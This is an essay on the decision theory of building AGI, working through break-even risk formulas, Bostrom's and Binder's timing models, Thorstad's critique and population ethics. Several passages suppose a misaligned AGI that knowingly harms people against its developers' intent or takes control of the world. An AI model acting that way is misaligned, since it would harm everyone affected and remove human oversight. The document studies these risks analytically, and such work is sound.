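# Weighing the expected benefits and harms of aligned and misaligned AGI

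## What is being compared, and how the sum is done

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. The hoped-for benefits include cures for most diseases and economic growth several times faster than today's, while the feared harms extend to the death of everyone. Arguments about whether and when to build such systems rarely depend on the difference between the two, so "AGI" here refers to both.

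People who weigh these benefits against these harms mostly do so as consequentialists, who judge an act or a policy by the value of its outcomes. Because the outcome is uncertain, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get the expected value. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, adds further conditions, which *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists as welfarism (only well-being has value in itself), impartiality (everyone's well-being counts the same) and aggregationism (it makes sense to add up the well-being of different people). Several writers on AGI calculate expected value but count only some people's well-being, which changes the answer a great deal.

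### The break-even risk

The simplest version needs three values. V_A is the value of the future if AGI arrives and is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. V_M is the value of the future if AGI arrives and is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. V_0 is the value of a future with no AGI, or with AGI only much later. Let p be the probability that AGI built now turns out misaligned. The expected value of building it is then

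(1 − p) × V_A + p × V_M

and building beats not building when this exceeds V_0. Rearranging gives V_A − V_0 > p × (V_A − V_M), so the two options break even at

p* = (V_A − V_0) / (V_A − V_M).

The numerator is the gain from getting aligned AGI, and the denominator is the whole distance between the good result and the bad one. Take V_A = 100 and V_0 = 10, numbers with no merit except easy arithmetic, and vary only the value of the misaligned future:

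| V_M | Break-even risk p* | Worth of cutting p from 20% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5 units |
| −100 | 45% | 10 units |
| 60 | none: building wins at any risk | 2 units |

In the last row the formula gives 225%, which is higher than any possible probability. A misaligned future worth 60 is better than a future without AGI worth 10, so even certain misalignment would not be a reason to hold back. Two people could agree on every technical fact about p and still use different rows, because they value the outcomes differently.

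Some of the best-known published calculations are special cases of this formula. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures value in years of life for people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Misalignment means immediate death, so V_M is 0 and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The economist Charles Jones measures value in discounted utility from consumption and survival. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, arrives at a cutoff of 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it, which is again p* with V_M at 0. (Where the zero sits is a convention. Adding 50 to all three values, or doubling them, leaves p* alone.)

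V_0 needs some care, because a world without AGI is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, and other technologies carry risks of catastrophe. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which a person can decline to play without losing anything.

The break-even risk also depends heavily on whether the alternative to AGI now is AGI never or AGI later. Suppose V_A is still 100 and V_M is still 0, but humanity can wait, has a 95% chance of getting through the wait, and then builds AGI with a 10% chance of misalignment. Ignoring the value of the waiting years themselves, V_0 is now 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5, and the break-even risk for building today drops from 90% to 14.5%. A very high break-even risk therefore usually comes from comparing AGI now with AGI never, and should not be used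 when building it later is an option.

The same distinction determines whether it is worse to reject a sound alignment scheme or to trust an unsound one. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that the first mistake loses comparatively little and the second loses an astronomical amount. That is right if rejection means waiting. In the example just given, the needless wait loses 14.5 units and the misplaced trust loses 85.5. If rejection means never having AGI, and V_0 is 10, the losses are 90 and 10, so rejecting a sound scheme is worse. Worley also assumes that AGI outcomes cluster near total success and total catastrophe. The formula does not need this assumption, since V_A and V_M can be averages over many outcomes, but the more varied those outcomes are, the harder the averages are to estimate.

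### The test for a policy

"Is AGI worth building?" is one question. "Is this reduction in risk worth its price?" is another, and most real decisions are of this second kind. Suppose a measure such as a delay, a testing regime or a research programme lowers p by some amount. It is worthwhile if

(cut in p) × (V_A − V_M) > value of the benefits it delays or forgoes.

V_0, the value of a world without AGI, has dropped out of the calculation. If AGI is coming anyway, that value affects how much to give up for safety only to the extent that a delay means living in that world for longer.

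With V_M at 0 and p at 20%, building has an expected value of 80, against 10 for abstaining. A measure that lowers p to 15% but uses up 4 units of value would raise the expected value of building to 81, so someone who favours building AGI should favour taking the measure over going ahead at once. Even in the bottom row of the table, where no level of risk would justify abstaining, the same cut in p is worth up to 2 units.

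The questions do interact when the risk is high and stopping is possible. At p = 95% and V_M = 0, building is worth 5 and abstaining 10. A measure that lowers p to 92% raises the value of building to 8, still less than 10, so the measure is worth nothing to someone able to abstain. It is worth 3 to someone who expects AGI to arrive regardless. Some of the disagreement over safety measures may come from different beliefs about whether anyone can stop. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) criticizes the usual focus on alignment for assuming that AGI is desirable, when whether to build it at all is the logically prior question.

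Delaying AGI means more exposure to background risk, the yearly chance of death or disaster from causes other than AGI. If that chance is 0.1% a year for the species as a whole, waiting ten years forfeits about 1% of the expected value of the future, or a little under 1 unit in the running example. Lowering p by five percentage points would easily outweigh that loss. Background risk that persists after AGI also shrinks V_A. A summary of David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports his finding that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. A civilisation facing a 10% chance of extinction every century can expect roughly ten more centuries, and one facing 1% can expect a hundred, so rescuing the safer civilisation from a single danger saves about ten times as many expected centuries.

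### What goes under each letter

Alignment here is a relation between an AI and particular people. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do, like a human assistant doing their best. An AI can meet this definition even if it misunderstands the request, lacks the skill to carry it out, or the request is unethical.

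*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind divides the harms into four kinds. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The other three are misuse, where a user directs the AI to do harm; mistakes, where the AI does not realise that harm will follow; and structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault. If p covers only misalignment, a war fought with obedient AGI on both sides belongs in V_A.

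V_A is also an average, and some of the futures it covers may not be good. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, their preferences, their interests or sound values, and notes that these can differ. King Midas got what he asked for, which was not what he wanted, and someone bent on harming others might get exactly what they intended. Suppose that in one aligned future out of four a tyrant directs the AGI and the result is worth 0, while the other three are worth 100. V_A is then 75. With V_M at 0 and V_0 at 10, the break-even risk falls from 90% to about 87%. The lower V_A also makes alignment work less valuable, since the five-point cut in p is now worth 3.75 units instead of 5.

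V_M also covers a range of outcomes. A misaligned AGI might kill everyone, take control and leave people alive, or do neither. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even a misaligned AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans. Loss of control without extinction may still count as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. This range of outcomes causes some confusion over numbers. If AGI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and half of the misaligned cases end in extinction, one person can quote a risk of 20% and another 10% without disagreeing. But multiplying the value of extinction by 20% would overstate the expected harm from extinction, because humans survive in half of the misaligned cases.

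### The ethical choices behind the values

Two people can agree on what a future would be like and still value it very differently, and no evidence about AI will settle that disagreement.

On an impersonal view, all welfare counts, including that of people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do counts. *Population Ethics*, from the same online textbook, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the person-affecting view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose a ten-year delay to AGI lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At 170,000 deaths a day, some 620 million people die during the delay, and aligned AGI might have saved only a quarter of them, about 155 million. The lower risk saves, in expectation, 80 million of the 8 billion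 people alive, so the delay does more harm than good if only they count. If the future could also hold a trillion people not yet born, and they count too, the lower risk adds 10 billion lives in expectation, and the benefit of the delay far exceeds the harm.

That last step relies on something like the total view, which ranks outcomes by the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, so that 100 people at level 10 are exactly as good as 200 at level 5. An impersonal view alone is not enough, because the average view is also impersonal, and on that view a future ten times as populous at the same level of well-being is no better. Applying the total view also requires deciding who counts as a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this choice with a single parameter between 0 and 1. At 0, resources that AI agents consume for their own ends are pure loss, and at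 1 they count as the legitimate welfare of humanity's successors. Changing this parameter changes V_M even if the events in that future stay the same.

Discounting gives future welfare less weight the further off it lies. At 3% a year, a good year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. The effect on Bostrom's simple calculation is drastic. With constant yearly death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, discounting at 3% shrinks the 40 years to about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. (The discount here is pure impatience. The chance of not living to enjoy the later years is already in the death rates.)

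Most people also think that a second helping of a good thing adds less than the first. Economists usually represent this with a function called constant relative risk aversion, in which consumption c has the utility

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1.

Jones adds a constant to the utility of consumption so that being alive is worth more than death, which he sets at zero. The number γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2 if γ is 1, by 4 if γ is 2, and by 8 if γ is 3. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for example, doubling today's consumption adds as much utility as going from that doubled level to infinity. On Jones's scale, a year of average American life today is worth 6 units, and with γ = 2 a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7. If consumption would otherwise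 stay at today's level, unlimited consumption would therefore justify at most a 1 in 7 risk of death.

The same function can be applied to years of life instead of consumption. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although the expected number of years is the same either way. He uses γ = 0.26, a figure from health economics. At that value, the flip is worth about 84% of what the person already has, so they decline. The curve is mild, so applying it to 1,400 years against 40, with no discounting, lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%.

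Prioritarianism, or giving priority to the worse off, is mathematically similar to diminishing returns but is a different idea. Diminishing returns concern how much good a benefit does the person who receives it, while prioritarians hold that even benefits of equal size matter more morally when they go to someone badly off. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, fixes his units so that a rise from 99 to 100 benefits a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, concludes that there can be stronger reason to help the worse-off person even when their benefit is smaller. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, explain that in practice one applies a function that flattens as it rises to each person's well-being, then adds up the results. With the square root as that function, Parfit's rise from 9 to 10 counts about three times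 as much as the rise from 99 to 100. For AGI, this gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor. All three groups have less to lose from a gamble, and the old and the sick also have less time to wait for better odds.

### The positions

Most of the main positions differ over which of these terms they put first. One is that the future is so large that preventing extinction outweighs almost any delay. Another is that people alive today gain from having AGI fairly soon, even at a high risk; Bostrom works this out in his paper without endorsing it as the whole of ethics. Economists following Jones weigh growth against extinction and find that the answer depends on γ and on whether AI lengthens lives. On the narrower question of policy, Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is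 justified in most of his scenarios, even with no value placed on future generations.

Other writers disagree about what the variables should include. Some hold that a future run by misaligned AI could still be valuable, which would raise V_M and might remove the break-even risk. Others argue that alignment alone does not make the outcome good. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma in which misaligned AGI might take over and aligned AGI might be catastrophically misused.

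The last position is that a good expected outcome does not justify the gamble. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* places the burden on those who would build AGI to show that the risks are manageable. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

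## The view that preventing extinction outweighs almost any delay

If all welfare counts, and a year of good life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, then nearly everyone with a stake in AGI has not been born yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) works out what follows from this view and reaches a very different answer from Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only people now alive. The 2003 paper begins with a calculation that seems to support hurrying.

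The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, and almost all of their energy goes to waste. If an advanced civilisation could use the output of each star to run 10^42 computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10^17, each star could support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. At a century per life, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or more than 10^28 fewer for each second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind has a life worth counting, Bostrom gives a more cautious figure that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay would then still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

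Extinction, however, would destroy all of this future, while a delay would lose only part of it. If the stars remain usable for T years, a delay of d years loses the fraction d/T. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains at least 1% of the total, so it is worth a delay of at least T/100 years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. For a utilitarian, he says, maximising expected welfare means in practice minimising existential risk.

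This result depends on the length of the future and not on the number of lives, because the figure of 10^38 appears in both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction and so cancels. Delay also loses territory, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts that loss at about one part in five billion a year, which would make a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk worth 50 million years of delay. An encyclopedia-style entry on *astronomical waste* argues that a cosmos about 10 billion years old is unlikely to lose more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year, which would double that to 100 million years.

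The argument doesn't depend on space settlement either. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord notes that humans have existed for about 300,000 years, that a typical species lasts about a million, and that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. If humanity gets only the typical lifespan, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 7,000 years, which is far less than 10 million years but still much longer than any pause in AI development that anyone has in mind.

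*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes the case with more modest assumptions. If a billion people lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, there would be 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He does not regard it as an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends. Besides extinction, the paper counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Giving up AGI for ever could therefore be an existential catastrophe itself, if maturity depends on AGI.

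### How long to wait

The figure of 10 million years assumes that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Damon Binder (2021) built a simple model of what happens when something might. Let h be the yearly background risk of extinction, and p(t) the probability that AGI launched in year t is misaligned and kills everyone. Humanity gets the good outcome if it survives until the launch and the launch succeeds, which has probability

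exp(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Differentiating shows that waiting a little longer helps as long as

−p′(t) > h × (1 − p(t)).

On the left is the speed at which the misalignment risk is falling. On the right is the background risk, multiplied by the chance that a launch now would go well. If p falls at a constant proportional rate r, the left side is r × p, and the two sides are equal when

p = h / (r + h).

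Humanity should wait until p falls to this level, then launch. Because p only ever falls in the model, the formula also gives the largest risk worth taking.

In Binder's example, the misalignment risk p falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, so the launch should come when p reaches about 1%. The table adds other values, with p starting at 20%.

| Background risk h, per year | Safety progress r, per year | Launch when p reaches | Wait | Chance of the good outcome |
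|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 72 years | 89% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99% |

In the first row, launching at once would give an 80% chance of the good outcome. Waiting a century would make the launch almost perfectly safe, but it is worse than waiting 30 years because humanity would have a 9.5% chance of dying out first. Waiting forever gives no chance of the good outcome. If safety research makes no progress (r = 0), the formula gives 100%, which means humanity should launch immediately at any risk short of certain failure. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

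In his model, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, reducing the risk from AGI by one percentage point justifies a delay of roughly ten years, a million times less than Bostrom's figure of 10 million years. Even eliminating the risk from AGI, starting from p = 20%, would justify a delay of at most 223 years. Preventing extinction can still outweigh a pause of a few years or decades if the pause reduces the risk enough, but not a delay of 10 million years.

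A lot depends on h, which nobody knows well. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year for natural causes. If those were the only background risk, cutting p by one percentage point would justify about 8,700 years of delay, and with r at 10%, humanity should wait until p fell to about 1 in 87,000. Most of the danger in waiting comes from human technology, above all weapons and engineered diseases. These risks count here only if they would kill everyone or permanently wreck the future. A war that killed half of humanity would be horrific but might not count, because the survivors could still go on to fill the galaxy.

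Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about the survival of the species. A government that feared a nuclear attack might use an h of 1% and would launch at a risk of 9%, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. He worries that sharing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger, by bringing p down to a level that a selfish actor accepts and humanity should not. This assumes that the government would otherwise have held back long enough for something better, such as a treaty, to come first. If p was going to fall to 9% anyway, the government would have launched at that point, and a technique that takes p straight from 12% to 8% makes the launch slightly safer.

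The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general argument against waiting. In their basic model, the yearly risk depends on the world's level of technology. Total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at each level, which lowers total risk if the dangers eventually fade. If they never fade, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice because the yearly risk then stays constant, which eventually leads to catastrophe. The economists imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to get through the nuclear standoffs a second time.

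The argument works well against slowing everything down but is much weaker against slowing AGI alone, because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, it covers only speeding up or slowing down every relevant technology together. In one of their examples, faster growth lowers the chance of survival because safety improves with time, however fast technology advances. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like the 1.5th power, the chance is zero. Alignment research may be like that safety factor if it needs years of thought more than it needs powerful AI to experiment on. For one-off risks, they find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. If a dangerous experiment is equally risky whenever someone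 performs it, doing it sooner doesn't change the risk. The risk of misalignment at launch is closer to this one-off kind, so the case for delay depends on whether launching AGI becomes safer with time.

### Whether the future is long enough

Bostrom's calculation depends on humanity having a very long future once it gets past the present danger. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high have little reason to expect such a long future.

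His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% it is 999. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, including the value of the century itself. Multiplying the two cancels r, so the benefit is f × v at any level of risk, and removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one more century of value.

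A given percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth less when the risk is higher. If the risk is 20% per century, a one-point reduction is worth a twentieth of a century, or about five years, of civilisation at its present value, whereas Bostrom's reasoning put it at millions of years.

Thorstad tries several ways to justify the larger figure. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth from now is worth a hundred times the present one, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Even a policy that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century. He succeeds with what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level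 if humanity survives this period. The table gives his results, in units of the present century's value, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The view therefore requires the dangerous period to be short and the later safety to be very good. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. With greater political unity, the government of a country that now holds 5% of the world's population would consider the interests of about twenty times as many people. That would help, but it would reduce risk by far less than the view requires. Settling other planets protects against asteroids, but Ord estimates natural risk at one in ten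 thousand over the next century, out of a total risk of one in six. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad takes the economic argument more seriously. It holds that as a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and staying alive matters more, so it spends more on safety, and risk might rise for a while and then fall. He objected that an early version by Aschenbrenner treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worrying risks come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that technology itself raises the risk unless policy holds it down. They believe this meets the criticism, and mathematically it seems to. But the result assumes a planner who sets safety policy well. Thorstad's other objection, that each country bears only part of the global risk and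 would like the others to pay for reducing it, still applies.

The most relevant reason for expecting later safety is that AGI might itself end the dangerous period, a possibility Thorstad sets aside in a footnote because it would take too long to assess. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, observes that misalignment is mostly a danger humanity faces once, at the transition, and so should not be modelled as a permanent yearly risk. An aligned system might then remove the other risks as well, though perhaps only if it gained a permanent advantage over every competitor, which many people would find alarming for other reasons. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent, which its author admits is a subjective judgement.

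Even a small chance of lasting safety gives survival a very large expected value. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will be safe for a billion years, and ignore every other possibility. Surviving the century is then worth 500,000 centuries in expectation, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 5,000. If the chance of lasting safety is only 0.5%, that percentage point is still worth 500 centuries. Thorstad's models show what follows if the risk is certain to stay high, so someone who is only fairly confident of that cannot use them to dismiss the long future. This is a strong reply, but it makes nearly all the value depend on one unlikely scenario.

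Thorstad also objects to the smallest numbers in this literature. A *Summary* of his later working paper on the moral mathematics of existential risk reports his view that leading models inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude, and his first example concerns cumulative risk. For humanity to have even Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century must be below about 1 in 540,000. If the background risk is anywhere near 0.1% a year, most of the 10^16 future lives would never have existed anyway, so a small effort this century does not save a small share of them.

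### Tiny probabilities and distant effects

Some people accept every step so far but still think the reasoning has gone wrong if an unlikely scenario decides everything. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that we should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A *Summary* of work by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gives the example of spending $1 billion on AI alignment for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now.

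Fanaticism is hard to reject. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions. Suppose someone starts with a guaranteed prize and is offered a long series of trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning by a thousandth of its current value. Every trade looks like an improvement, yet after 28,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts the final gamble reckless. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, and turns down a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

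Timidity may be the least bad of these. A timid theory might set an upper limit on how good any future can be, so that 10^38 lives are not vastly better than 10^16. Extinction could still be the worst possible outcome, and preventing it could still matter a great deal, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

Greaves and MacAskill's second reply is that the problem may not arise for AGI, because the probabilities are not tiny. The philosopher Émile Torres reports Ord's estimate of about a 1-in-10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and an estimate above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of building superintelligence. Few people would call it fanatical to take precautions against a 1-in-10 chance of death. Even the billion-dollar example is less extravagant than it sounds, because a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving the 8 billion people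 now alive amounts to 80,000 lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each, without counting future generations.

But a decision depends on how much the action changes the risk, and that change can be tiny even when the risk is large. An international agreement to delay AGI might lower p by several percentage points. One person's donation might lower it by a billionth of a point, and the donation's value could then depend entirely on the size of the future. So the reply works well for governments and large AI companies, but less well for individuals deciding what to do with their money. It also doesn't address the other improbability. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10, the chance that the future is as large as Bostrom describes may be very small.

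Another doubt is whether anyone can foresee the effects of present actions over thousands of years, let alone a billion. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) has a section on this problem, which philosophers call cluelessness. The mild form poses little problem, because an act's countless unpredictable consequences cancel in expectation if they are as likely to be good as bad. The serious form arises when there are substantial reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no sensible way to weigh them.

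Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers the effect of bringing all forms of progress forward by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of the sun, this replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final and presumably much higher one. But if progress itself causes the end, for instance through a technology that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year at today's quality of life. If today's quality of life is 100 and the final year's is 1,000, the advance gains 900 in the first case and loses 100 in the second. Ord doesn't say which case is more likely, and it isn't obvious how anyone would find out.

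Uncertainty about long-run effects is less of a problem for preventing extinction than for most attempts to shape the future. Extinction is permanent, so it isn't necessary to trace a long chain of causes to know that the effect of preventing it will last. The only further assumption needed is that the future would be good on the whole if humanity survived. It is harder to say whether delaying AGI prevents extinction. A pause might give alignment researchers time, or it might hand the lead to a less careful developer, and it prolongs exposure to other dangers. Whether a delay does good or harm over a billion years depends on these effects, which are hard to predict even over the next few decades. The potential size of the future makes the decision more important, but it doesn't make it clearer whether a delay would help.

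### The value of a misaligned future

V_M is at or near zero throughout this argument. For Binder, this follows from treating misalignment as extinction and counting only the chance of the good outcome. In Bostrom's 2013 paper, it follows from the definition of existential catastrophe, which includes what he calls flawed realisation, in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable form.

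But unlike an asteroid that wiped out humanity, a misaligned AGI that took over might use the stars' energy, which matters for the argument in *Astronomical Waste*. Writers disagree about whether that use would have any value, and some think it could have a great deal. If V_M were half of V_A, Bostrom's calculation would justify a delay of 5 million years, instead of 10 million, to reduce misalignment risk by one percentage point, which makes no practical difference. In Binder's model, the acceptable risk at launch would double from about 1% to 2%, and it would keep rising as V_M approached V_A. If V_M were negative because the misaligned future contained enormous suffering, the acceptable risk would be lower than 1% and the wait longer.

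## The view that people alive today gain from AGI soon

In Binder's model, the danger of delaying AGI is that humanity might go extinct first, with an illustrative probability of 0.1% a year. Any one person faces a much greater danger, because people also die of ordinary causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom calculates when AGI should arrive if only people now alive count. The yearly background risk is then 2.5% instead of 0.1%, and most of his results follow from that difference.

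Bostrom was responding to calls to ban AGI, including the one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He answers that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. He compares the decision to heart surgery, where whether and when to operate depends on how much the patient values distant years, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available soon. His models include a counterpart to each of these factors. One reader objected that failed surgery kills only the patient, whereas a failed AGI launch would kill everyone, including people who had wanted to wait.

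### The break-even risk for people now alive

The figure of 40 remaining years is the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Someone whose annual risk of death stayed at 0.07% would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom considers this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

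Let m0 be the yearly death rate before AGI and m1 the rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant death rate m lives 1/m years on average, so V_0 is q0/m0 and V_A is q1/m1. With V_M at 0, the break-even risk is

p* = 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

| Years left with aligned AGI | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
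|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AGI adds only 20 years to life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. If quality of life does not improve, the break-even risk falls to one-third.

Some readers doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If half of humanity gets 1,400 years and the other half keeps its 40, the average is 720 and the break-even risk is still 94%. If only one person in a hundred gets the treatment, the average is under 54 years and the break-even risk is 25%. The result therefore holds under considerable inequality, but not if a tiny elite keeps the treatment to itself. Others objected that death may not be the worst outcome. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years as bad as the years under aligned AGI would be good, the break-even risk would be 49%.

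These are probabilities of extinction. Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher, plausibly 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might well leave some or all people alive. On his assumptions, even certain misalignment would be worth accepting if it left people with more than 40 good years each on average.

A reader on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, objected to the 97% figure. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch, so the reader compared two policies. The first brings a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. The second kills 97% of people for certain and gives the rest 1,400 years. Both yield an average of 42 years, more than the 40 expected without AGI, yet nearly everyone would find the second policy monstrous.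 The first looks even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, because under the second the survivors could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that he did not mean it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat letting technology advance differently from a lottery that kills people, even if the consequences are equally good by some measure. The lottery would also make people's lives extremely unequal, which egalitarians object to.

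The point about inequality is fair, because in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance seems weaker. It might apply to a government that declines to ban AGI, but a company that launches a system it believes could kill everyone is closer to running the lottery. The distinction is also irrelevant to someone who judges policies only by their outcomes. The objection doesn't depend on the number 97, because Bostrom's later models often favour launching with a substantial risk remaining, and a one-in-three chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as killing 2.7 billion people.

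### When to launch

The break-even risk compares launching now with never launching. If safety research is making AGI less dangerous, people now alive may do better to wait a while, and Bostrom calculates how long. Suppose safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. Starting from p0, the risk after t years is

p(t) = p0 × exp(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

For 5% yearly progress, r is 0.0513. A person's expected remaining life, if the launch comes at time t, is

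E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 × t)) / m0 + exp(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1.

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years of life that would follow.

The best launch date is the one at which waiting slightly longer makes no difference. Someone alive just before a launch has (1 − p)/m1 years to look forward to. Waiting gives that person some more ordinary life, at a rate of one year per year, and lowers the risk at a rate of r × p, which is worth r × p/m1 years. But the person may also die during the wait, at a rate of m0, and lose everything that the launch would have brought. Setting the gains equal to the loss and multiplying through by m1 gives

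m1 + r × p = m0 × (1 − p),

and so the launch should come when

p = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0).

This rule is the same as Binder's, except that it uses the individual's death rate instead of the extinction rate and includes a small correction, m1, for the ordinary life lived while waiting. If the risk is already below the threshold, the launch should happen immediately.

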